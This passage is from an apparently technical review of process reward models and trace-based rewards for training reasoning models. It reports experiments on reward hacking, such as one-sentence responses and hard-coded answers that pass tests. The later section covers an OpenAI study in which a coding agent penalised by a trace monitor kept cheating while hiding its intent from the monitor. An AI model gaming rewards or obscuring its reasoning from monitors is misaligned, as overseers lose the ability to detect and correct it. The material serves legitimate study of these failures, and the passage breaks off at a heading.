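The best-known result in favour of PRMs did not involve training the solver. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on solutions to MATH, a dataset of harder problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. To make better use of the annotators' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step.

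The researchers then had a fixed solver based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and kept the highest-scoring solution to each. The PRM's top-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. A PRM with many exploitable errors might have done worse when there were more solutions to score, so this is good evidence that the PRM could reliably score this solver's normal output.

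The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds learned from the same solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. They attribute the advantage to credit assignment, since step labels show where a solution went wrong and not just that it did. They also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer error rates with both methods because that study had far fewer step labels.

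OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and presents it as both safer and more accurate. The word "rewarding" is easy to misread, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning of the solver for later work, so no solver could learn what the PRM scored highly.

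Later research has been less favourable to using process reward models (PRMs) in training. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat outcome reward models (ORMs) at selecting solutions when reliable step scores are available. In reinforcement learning, the advantage is less clear. Output rewards sometimes do better, and training with PRMs can lead to severe reward hacking.

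### What a step score means

Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers now generate them automatically. One method has a model continue a partial solution several times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the latest step gets a score of 0.75. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and uses them to train a PRM for ordinary written proofs.

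Sampled continuations measure a step's value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from there, while human annotators and proof checkers usually judge whether the step is correct. A step can be correct without making success more likely. If the solver usually fails a problem, an opening sentence such as "we need to find x" might get nearly 1 from a PRM trained on correctness and only 0.1 from one trained on value.

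A developer must also combine the step scores into one number for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other options include the sum, the last score and the minimum. These rules rank four traces very differently when applied to invented scores from a PRM that judges correctness.

| Trace | Step scores | Sum | Last step | Minimum | Product |
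|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Same solution, last step restated twice | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Early mistake, polished ending | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, which is the problem that potential-based shaping addresses. Using only the last score ranks the solution with the early mistake above the sound one, unless the PRM lowers its later scores after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues' labels were meant to train the PRM to do this, since they marked every step after the first mistake as incorrect.

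Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores penalises the early mistake but gives the highest score to the opening sentence on its own. Adding a step can never raise the result and may lower it, so in training the solver can learn to stop writing early. This hardly matters when a developer is choosing among finished solutions, because they all contain an attempt at the problem.

### A trace score that improved accuracy

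Some trace rewards do help. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, scored how a trace constructs its argument, using categories from Toulmin's theory of argument and Flavell's theory of metacognition. A small classifier assigns each sentence any of eight roles, including claim, evidence, qualifier (an expression of certainty or uncertainty) and monitoring (checking one's own progress). The score is a weighted average of two parts:

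TRACE = 0.7 V + 0.3 C

V measures how closely the roles in each sentence match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the trace. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. C depends on the transitions between sentences:

C = ½ [(good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1]

Evidence followed by a claim counts as a good transition, and monitoring followed by a qualifier counts as a bad one. If 5 of 10 transitions are good and 1 is bad, C is 0.7. With a V of 0.8, the total is 0.77, regardless of whether the sentences are true.

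Across 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Yang chose their lists of good and bad transitions partly by testing which gave the highest correlation. The correlation also doesn't show that training a model to score higher would make it more accurate.

For that, they ran a reinforcement learning experiment. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on GSM8K using GRPO. Its reward was

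R = 2 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + TRACE + length score

The length score rises towards 1 as the trace gets longer, and is about 0.9 at 30 sentences. A comparison model received the accuracy and length rewards without TRACE. Kim and Yang tested both models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that they did not use for training.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without TRACE | Trained with TRACE |
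|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.75% | 77.86% | 84.69% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.80% | 57.93% | 59.90% |

The trace reward added 6.8 percentage points on GSM8K, or about 90 of the 1,319 test problems, and 2 points on ARC-Challenge. The comparison model makes this better evidence than a before-and-after test. But Kim and Yang report one figure for each model and no spread across repeated runs, so the gains, especially the smaller one, could be partly luck.

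The weights may help to explain the success. A wrong answer can get at most 1 for TRACE and just under 1 for length, while a right answer gets at least 2. A right answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, however well argued the wrong one is. TRACE can affect the ranking only among correct responses or among incorrect ones.

TRACE may have been most useful when the four responses in a GRPO group were all right or all wrong. The accuracy reward then cancels out and gives no training signal, but TRACE still distinguishes between the responses. The solver could already answer three quarters of the problems, so groups with four right answers were probably common. When all four answers were wrong, TRACE would have favoured the best-argued one.

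The experiment measured accuracy but not the effect on oversight. Because TRACE gives lower scores to hedged claims and repeated self-checking, a model could raise its score by leaving its doubts out of the trace. A monitor looking for signs of uncertainty would then find fewer of them, even if the answers had improved.

### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a PRM supplies the entire reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME. One run used a PRM from Skywork and the other a PRM from Qwen. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

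The two runs failed differently. With the Skywork PRM, the solver wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or roughly one of the 30 problems. With the Qwen PRM, the solver learned to write a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero.

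To estimate how much of the gain in the Skywork run came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained solver's responses to 2025 AIME problems while preserving the mathematics. If the PRM was rewarding the mathematics, the scores should have stayed about the same.

| Responses to AIME 2025 | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

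Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Accuracy on the training problems barely changed, so much of the remaining 57% may reflect mathematical content that the PRM overrates rather than better reasoning. Rephrasing the responses from before training would have been a useful control, since rephrasing might slightly lower any response's score.

Other tests in the paper suggest that this effect is small for ordinary text. Rephrasing existing solutions lowered the score from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. Training seems to have produced a style that affected the score more, which a developer who ran only the rephrasing test would have missed. The comparison is inexact because the two Skywork models differ in size.

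How each PRM combines its step scores helps to explain the failures. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, and the reward is its last estimate. A solver that stopped after an opening sentence on a hard problem would earn little, so it has a reason to keep writing. But an early mistake lowers the reward only if it still affects the PRM's last estimate. In the tests on existing solutions, inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen PRM. A long solution with a convincing ending could therefore score well despite its mistakes.

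The Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step, and the reward is the lowest step score. The solver was bad at AIME problems, so almost any mathematics it attempted risked a low score. If each step has a 90% chance of passing, a ten-step solution passes throughout only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a single step. A step with no mathematics almost always passes. The Qwen PRM's scores also depended little on the question. They fell by an average of only 0.07 when the researchers deleted the question, so a sentence that would suit any problem was unlikely to score low.

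Lightman and colleagues had run into a milder version of this problem while collecting labels. In an early phase, annotators graded several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one marked positive, or neutral if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. The researchers later had annotators grade complete solutions instead.

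The combination rule cannot fully explain the one-sentence response, however, because the last score and the minimum are the same when a response has only one step. Using the last score with the Qwen PRM would make longer solutions less risky, but it would still give the sentence nearly full marks. The reward also depends on what the PRM learned to predict, and a PRM trained to find errors is not trained to mark down a response for being unfinished. Tiwari and colleagues used a different rule with each PRM, so their experiment does not separate the two causes.

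In the terms of the previous section, the Skywork run resembles decoupling, since the trace's score kept rising while accuracy hardly changed. The Qwen run resembles interference, because the solver stopped giving answers. But accuracy started so low that it could not fall far in either run.

### Whether the output reward made the difference

These results may differ because Kim and Yang kept an output reward and Tiwari and colleagues did not, although the two experiments also differed in many other ways. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a reason to expect the output reward to matter. Checking final answers with a program removed a reward model that solvers could exploit, and a PRM brings one back at the level of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on PRM scores as the main reward.

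| | Kim and Yang | Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Training problems | GSM8K, grade-school level | AIME 2024, competition level |
| Accuracy without the trace reward | About 75% before training | Near zero |
| Trace grader | Classifier of argument roles | PRMs for mathematical steps |
| Combination rule | Weighted average | Last score or minimum |
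| Other rewards | Correct answer and length | None |

Kim and Yang's preliminary experiments are closer to a fair test. When they trained on TRACE alone, the responses shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. The formula allows this because a trace of one plain claim already has the highest possible V. Adding the length reward stopped the shrinking, but the solver then wrote well-structured reasoning with no factual connection to the problem. Adding the accuracy reward as well reduced both failures.

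These two failures look much like the ones under the Qwen and Skywork PRMs, although the grader was completely different. That supports the idea that the output reward matters. But Kim and Yang describe the preliminary runs only in words, so readers cannot tell how accurate the solvers were or how much the accuracy reward helped.

A third experiment has numerical results, but every version it tests includes the output reward. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight responses per problem. Their grader was a version of the same Qwen PRM modified to give better-calibrated estimates. They compared an output reward alone, an output reward plus the PRM score, and a version that subtracts the wrong responses' average PRM score from each wrong response's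 score.

| Test | Output reward only | Plus PRM score | Plus adjusted PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4% | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3% | 30.8% | 35.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| MinervaMath | 14.6% | 20.2% | 22.1% |

With an output reward in place, the plain PRM score did not make the solver collapse, but it didn't reliably help either. It lowered accuracy slightly on two of these tests and raised it on the other two. Wrong responses averaged about 0.56 on the PRM, so the plain score gave them a substantial bonus. The adjustment, which ties the trace reward to the result, did better on all four tests. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also tried several other ways of adding PRM scores, with four responses per problem. These reached 61–66% on MATH-500, below the 68.4% from the output reward alone, though the model trained with only the output reward had twice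 as many responses to learn from. Keeping an output reward may therefore prevent the worst failures without making a trace reward worthwhile.

An output reward is not always necessary, either. Uesato and colleagues trained a solver with a PRM and no separate reward for correct answers, and it still improved. Several features of their method limited how far the solver could exploit the PRM. The solver returned to its original fine-tuned weights before each round of imitation, and there were only five rounds. Solutions normally continued until they gave an answer, so the solver could not stop after an opening sentence. The researchers also used final-answer error to choose which round to keep, so correct answers influenced the result without being part of the reward.

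A matched comparison would use the same starting solver, problems, PRM, combination rule, length reward and amount of training. One copy of the solver would learn from the output reward, another from the trace reward, and others from both at several values of λ. Each copy's training would need to be repeated several times, because reinforcement learning results can vary by chance.

A fair test of adding an output reward needs problems that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If Tiwari and colleagues' solver could solve only one of its 30 training problems, an output reward would have been zero for nearly every response to the other 29. It would have cancelled out within most groups, and the training signal would still have come mostly from the PRM, so adding one to their experiment might have changed very little.

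Testing the account of the two failures would also require trying both combination rules with each PRM. If taking the minimum score causes the solver to stop writing, the solver should write shorter responses with the Skywork PRM under that rule, and longer ones with the Qwen PRM when only the last score is used. If the solver returns to the one-sentence response with the Qwen PRM under either rule, the more likely cause is that this PRM does not penalise unfinished work.

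Final-answer accuracy would not be enough to judge the traces. Human raters could check the steps of correctly answered problems, as Uesato and colleagues did, without knowing how each solver was trained. They should rate solutions taken directly from each solver, because having a PRM choose the best of many attempts would again mix the effects of training and selection.

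## Rewarding good reasoning only when the result is good

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues got their best results when they made the PRM score depend on whether the answer was right. Other researchers have extended this idea. The simplest version is a gate that counts the trace reward only if the output passes its check.

### Adding the scores or gating them

Suppose a grader rates the quality of a trace, q, from 0 to 1, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer can combine them in two ways:

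additive reward = correct + λq

gated reward = correct × (1 + λq)

With λ = 2, the two rules rank these responses in opposite orders.

| Response | Quality | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, polished trace | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Right answer, terse trace | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Under the additive rule, a wrong answer earns more reward than a right one whenever λ times its advantage in reasoning quality is more than 1. At λ = 2, an advantage of just over 0.5 is enough, while at λ = 1 or below this cannot happen. Kim and Yang's weights also prevented it for their solver, without a gate.

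Lowering λ doesn't fully solve the problem with GRPO. If every response in a group is wrong, the additive rewards are λ times the trace scores. The original GRPO formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels out. In these groups, λ = 0.01 pushes the solver towards polished traces as hard as λ = 1 does. With a gate, all the responses earn 0, so there is no push.

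If every response is right, the two rules give identical rewards. They differ only in groups that contain at least one wrong answer.

### A gate for code

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a gate to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes its reasoning and then a program. It earns one point for following the required format and another if the program passes every test. It also earns the trace score, between 0 and 1, but only if the program passes.

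To train the trace grader, the researchers had a larger model write reasoning for coding problems, then produce improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The grader learned from pairs of traces by minimising

loss = −log σ(score of better trace − score of worse trace)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a probability. If the grader scores the two traces equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the better trace 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13.

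The comparison model received the format and test rewards but not the trace score. The overall average covers four families of coding tests, including LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Overall average | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Format and tests | 54.9% | 58.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Format, tests and gated trace score | 58.5% | 68.3% | 20.8% | 9.7% |

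The gated trace score raised the average by 3.6 percentage points. It also shortened responses on LiveCodeBench by 23%, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning. With the same grader, a mathematics model's average on three tests rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, but its score on MATH-500 did not change, and its gain on AIME came from two problems out of 30.

Fan and colleagues also tried two looser rules for 500 training steps. One added the trace score, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests the program passed. Both did worse than the strict gate on LiveCodeBench, and addition did worst. Under addition, the trace score approached 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated, whereas under the gate the trace score rose slowly and performance improved with it.

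In that experiment λ was 1, so a failing program could at best tie with a passing one in the same format. Wrong answers ranking above right ones therefore cannot explain the experiment's failure. It more likely came from groups in which every program failed, because only the traces distinguished those programs. Adding the trace score also narrows the gap between passing and failing programs in mixed groups. For example, a passing program with a trace score of 0.1 leads a failing one with 0.9 by only 0.2 points.

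On 219 hand-checked pairs of traces, the trace grader chose the better one only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. With a gate, it may therefore be possible to use a grader that would otherwise be too unreliable. It is less clear what the model learned from such a weak signal. Replacing the grader with a general-purpose reward model gave worse results, which suggests that the grader's judgments mattered. But the traces also became shorter, so a gated reward for brevity would have been a useful control.

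The link between good reasoning and working code was also weaker than the method's rationale suggests. Before the main experiment, Fan and colleagues had a model write solutions to coding problems and asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning. Among 33,146 solutions whose code matched their reasoning, the program passed 27% of the time when the reasoning was flawless and 23% when it was flawed. The difference is small, though with so many solutions it is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 62% of the passing programs came with flawed reasoning.

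### Measuring whether a trace helps

A gate rewards a good trace that accompanies a right answer, even if the trace contributed nothing to the answer. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceLift, a method meant to measure that contribution. One model, the planner, writes only the reasoning. Another model, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the final program or answer. Training changes only the planner.

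The researchers run the executor several times with the trace and several times without it. The difference in its success rate is the trace's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the trace − success rate without it

reward = ½ × (1 if the executor's output passes, otherwise 0) + ½ × quality × uplift

Suppose the executor succeeds in two of three runs with the trace and one of three without it, so the uplift is 1/3. If the trace has a quality score of 0.9 and the executor's output passes, the reward is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If a trace makes the executor less successful, its uplift is negative, so a misleading trace with a high quality score lowers the planner's reward more than an equally harmful trace with a low one.

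The quality score comes from a grader trained to tell sound traces from copies with small planted errors, such as an off-by-one mistake. On new mathematics problems, it scored the sound trace higher in 99% of comparisons, though the planted errors were the same kinds as in its training data.

Han and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately with a 7-billion-parameter planner on coding tasks.

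| Reward for the planner | Average on code tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Tests only | 52.28% |
| Tests + quality | 51.55% |
| Quality × uplift, without the tests term | 52.69% |
| Tests + quality × uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89% |
| TraceLift with a prompted judge as the grader | 51.55% |

TraceLift beat the tests-only reward by 2.6 percentage points here and by 2.0 and 2.4 points with two other planners. On mathematics, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points. Adding the quality score without multiplying it by uplift gave a slightly lower average than using the tests alone.

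Differences of about a point in the table may be chance. Han and colleagues also varied the number of executor runs used to estimate uplift. One run each with and without the trace gave an average of 53.75%, three gave 54.89% and five gave 53.18%, even though more runs make the estimate more accurate. They suggest that averaging over five runs weakened the contrast between traces, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the drop. The 3.3-point advantage of multiplying by uplift over adding the quality score is more convincing.

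One of the paper's examples shows how a short trace can help. The task was to check whether a string consists of lowercase letters, one underscore and more lowercase letters. Planners trained without TraceLift described a pattern that could match just part of a longer string. The TraceLift planner specified that the pattern must match the whole string, and this small addition changed the program the executor wrote.

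### When every trace gets the same score

For the last row of the table, Han and colleagues replaced the trained grader with an ordinary language model given the same scoring instructions. This model gave 573 of 600 traces a perfect score. A lemma in the paper explains why such a judge is almost useless.

Suppose the judge gives every trace in a GRPO group the same score, c. Let p_i be the executor's success rate with trace i, and p_0 its success rate without a trace. The expected reward is

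½p_i + ½c(p_i − p_0) = ½(1 + c)p_i − ½c·p_0

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average, leaving the success rate multiplied by a positive constant. The judge therefore has no effect on how the traces rank.

Four invented traces illustrate this. Without a trace, the executor succeeds 40% of the time. The last four columns give each trace's expected advantage, not divided by the standard deviation.

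| Trace | Success rate | Quality | Tests only | Judge gives every trace 1 | Quality × uplift | Quality added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and careful | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Useful but terse | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Polished but useless | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.16 | +0.05 |
| Terse and useless | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

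A judge that gives every trace a perfect score reproduces the tests-only advantages. A more discriminating judge separates the two useful traces, but under TraceLift its scores for the two useless ones have no effect because their uplift is zero. If the developer adds the quality score instead of multiplying by it, the polished but useless trace ranks above the useful but terse one.

The prompted-judge experiment also serves as a control. Its reward used several executor runs per trace but did no better than the tests-only reward, which used one. TraceLift's advantage therefore probably did not come simply from running the executor more often.

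### Predicting the outcome at each step

A gate needs a way to check every output during training, and so does TraceLift. Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed for mathematics, replaces the check with a learned prediction. For each step t, a reward model estimates h_t, the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step, given that it has been right so far. The step then earns

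reward for step t = log(1 − h_t)

Adding up the rewards gives the logarithm of the predicted chance that the whole solution is right:

total reward = log[(1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_T)]

If a solution has three steps with h values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, its predicted chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. The step rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69, so the doubtful last step receives most of the penalty.

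Under Conditional Reward Modeling, no step can earn more than zero, so the solver cannot raise its total by restating earlier steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained solvers with two other kinds of PRM, rewards rose quickly, but responses became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. This did not happen with Conditional Reward Modeling.

The total can reward stopping early, because it is the logarithm of Lightman and colleagues' product rule, which scores a harmless opening sentence above a real attempt at a hard problem. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared several rewards. Their solver's accuracy was high, so it evidently did not learn to stop after such a sentence.

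| Reward | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 43.3% |
| Checked final answers | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling + checked answers | 80.4% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 33.3% |

The learned reward did better than checking final answers on all six tests, including two not in the table. Combining the two did better than the learned reward alone on every test except AIME 2024, where the number of correct answers fell from 13 to 10 out of 30, but results on such a small test can vary that much.

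This is strong evidence that a trace reward can work without an output reward, but the method has no guarantee against exploitation. Zhang and colleagues derive the method from potential-based shaping, using the logarithm of the predicted chance of success as the potential. Because that potential does not return to a fixed value when the solution ends, the solver can still gain reward from a wrong solution that the reward model rates as correct.

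How the reward model is trained matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained it on whether each solution's final answer was right and, for wrong solutions, where the first error occurred. They varied how many first-error labels it received, then used it to choose among a smaller solver's solutions to MATH-500 problems.

| Share of first-error labels used | Best of 8 solutions | Best of 128 solutions |
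|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Without these labels, choosing from more solutions made the results worse, and picking the best of 128 scored below a simple majority vote (44.8%). The reward model was evidently overrating some wrong solutions, and a larger pool contained more of them. Tying step scores to the outcome was not enough here, because the reward model also needed to learn where solutions went wrong.

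The predictions may also fail on unfamiliar material. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues report that many perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. *The Imitation Game* (2026) cautions that two PRMs trained only on mathematics have limited value as rewards for other kinds of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues got good results in subjects such as biology and physics, but they trained a new reward model on those subjects and used it only to select answers.

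### A reasoning score that brought no benefit

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions and to admit when they do not know. The outcome reward, r, is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In an appendix, they tested three ways of including a reasoning-quality score, q, in the reward. They measured truthfulness as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

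| Method | Reward | Truthfulness | Reasoning score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | r | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Multiplicative | r × (1 + q) | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| Additive | r + λq | 36.1 | 59.1 |
| Conditional | q if the answer is right, otherwise r | 35.6 | 55.1 |

None of the three versions improved truthfulness. Only the additive version improved the reasoning score, and it lowered truthfulness by about a point. The differences are small and come from one model on one benchmark, so the evidence that the reasoning score did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help.

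Two of these formulas also have side effects that Fan and colleagues' gate avoids. Under the conditional rule, a right answer with a trace score of 0.1 earns only 0.1, barely more than "I don't know" earns. Fan and colleagues' rule would give it 1.1, not counting the format point. Under the multiplicative rule, a wrong answer earns −1.9 with a trace score of 0.9 but −1.1 with a trace score of 0.1, so the solver is better off reasoning badly when its answer is wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the gate that worked for code.

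The reasoning score may also have added little information. Before training, right answers scored 92% for reasoning, wrong answers 12% and "I don't know" 0%, so the score was largely a second measure of correctness. If nearly all right answers have good traces, a gated score hardly distinguishes between them. In Fan and colleagues' coding problems, most passing programs had flawed reasoning, which left more room for improvement. However, different judges scored the two sets of traces, so this comparison is only suggestive.

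### Problems the solver never gets right

A gate gives no guidance on problems that the solver always gets wrong, because every response in the group earns 0. An additive reward would still provide a signal in these groups, so a solver that gets seven of eight steps right might learn something from the attempt. Such partial credit was one of the original reasons for grading steps. But if the grader is unreliable, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the signal may teach the solver little except how to make its reasoning look polished.

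TraceLift has the same gap. If the executor fails both with and without the trace, the uplift is zero. Conditional Reward Modeling still provides a signal in such cases because it never checks the answer, but the solver can therefore exploit errors in the reward model's predictions.

Some tasks produce many such groups. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built puzzles in which a model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. In half of the puzzles, a link is missing and the right response is "Unknown". On puzzles with a complete chain, three small models had almost zero accuracy once the chain was longer than six steps.

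Their remedy, ANCHOR, puts a correct worked solution into each group. If four wrong responses earn 0 and the worked solution earns 1, the average is 0.2, so the worked solution has an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.2. This restores the signal, but only where somebody can supply a correct solution. Liu, Dhole and colleagues could do so because a program generated their puzzles. The solver then partly learns to imitate a trace it did not write.

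*The Imitation Game* describes a different approach for problems generated from code. The approach uses the problems' multi-step structure to give a score between 0 and 1, so that partly correct reasoning gets partial credit.

### Right answers with misleading traces

On problems that the solver always gets right, a gated reward depends entirely on the traces. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the tests alone would give no signal there. But the trace grader also gains influence as the solver improves. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, lowering λ does not reduce that influence, for the same reason as in groups where every answer is wrong.

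If the trace did not produce the answer, this extra training may improve only the wording. Fan and colleagues' preliminary study suggests that such cases can be common. They set aside about a quarter of 44,000 solutions because the code did not match the reasoning. Despite its name, their reinforcement learning method, Consistency-Gated GRPO, does not check for this mismatch. The tests check only the program, and the grader is given only the problem and the trace, so a passing program earns the full trace score even if the trace describes a different algorithm.

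The date-sorting example shows what this means for oversight. The tests pass stored answers, so the gate is open for both of the hacks.

| Response | Trace | Code | Advantage, points added | Advantage, trace point gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plans a real function | Correct | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| B | Plans to store the answers | Stored answers | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| C | Describes a real function | Stored answers | +0.5 | +0.75 |
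| D | Plans a real function | Has a bug | −0.5 | −1.25 |

Gating lowers the advantage of the buggy program, as it should, but it raises the advantage of the hack with the innocent trace as much as that of the honest solution. Gating depends on the accuracy of the output check, which here passes both programs.

TraceLift's uplift would remove part of this problem, since a trace that does not affect the executor gets no credit for quality. It would not prevent hacking, because a trace that tells the executor to store the answers also helps it pass the tests. A separate executor might make such a plan easier to detect, because the executor does not learn during training and the planner would probably have to state the plan clearly enough for it to follow. A model that writes both the trace and the output would not have to do this. Han and colleagues found that their mathematics planners also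 improved when they wrote the final answers themselves, but higher accuracy does not show that those answers followed from the traces.

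## Penalising bad intentions in the traces of coding agents

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a real experiment that closely resembles the date-sorting example. Researchers at OpenAI penalised a coding agent for traces that showed an intention to cheat. An agent is a model that works in several steps, here by viewing and editing files between stretches of reasoning. The researchers found that the penalty reduced cheating, but that their monitor then missed almost all the cheating that remained. They call this obfuscation, meaning a change in traces, produced by training, that hides misbehaviour from a monitor.

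### A monitor without a penalty

Baker and colleagues first used a monitor that did not affect the reward. They were training what was then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model to add features to a codebase until all the unit tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read each run and flagged signs that the agent had bypassed the tests instead of adding the features.

To measure how much cheating the monitor caught, the researchers needed cases they could identify without it. Two cheats had spread to nearly every training environment, and a simple text search could find both afterwards.

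| What the monitor read | First cheat caught | Second cheat caught | Average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the trace cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. Precision, the share of flags that fell on one of the two known cheats, probably understates both monitors' accuracy, because they were meant to flag any kind of misbehaviour and the text search found only those two. The monitor flagged one of the two cheats before the staff noticed it, and it also found others that worked only on particular problems. The researchers then repaired the environments.

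### Adding the penalty

To test putting such a monitor into the reward, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model in the same kind of environment. The model received a small codebase with some failing tests and earned a reward if it made them all pass. The researchers deliberately left the tests editable but instructed the agent in the prompt not to edit them. A run counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers restored the originals. Neither the reward nor the monitor used this check.

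The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the trace. The baseline agent earned its reward by passing the tests, while the penalised agent also needed a trace that the monitor did not flag. This reverses Fan and colleagues' gate, because a flagged trace now cancels the reward for a passing program.

The baseline agent cheated more often and more openly as training went on. By halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly all of its cheating, even though nobody had updated it. The penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

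The penalty helped at first but later did harm. Baker and colleagues showed this with rejection sampling, in which they let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent gave more honest solutions than the baseline under this procedure, and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low.

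A developer who stopped before that point would have had a more capable agent that was no less safe. But the researchers could see the turning point only because they could restore the original tests, and developers have no comparable check for most kinds of misbehaviour.

Filtering also had a drawback, because midway through training the baseline agent often produced no attempt that the monitor would accept. If one in 20 attempts at a task were acceptable, the monitor would reject all 32 attempts only 19% of the time, so acceptable attempts must have become rarer than that on many tasks.

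### Why cheating still paid

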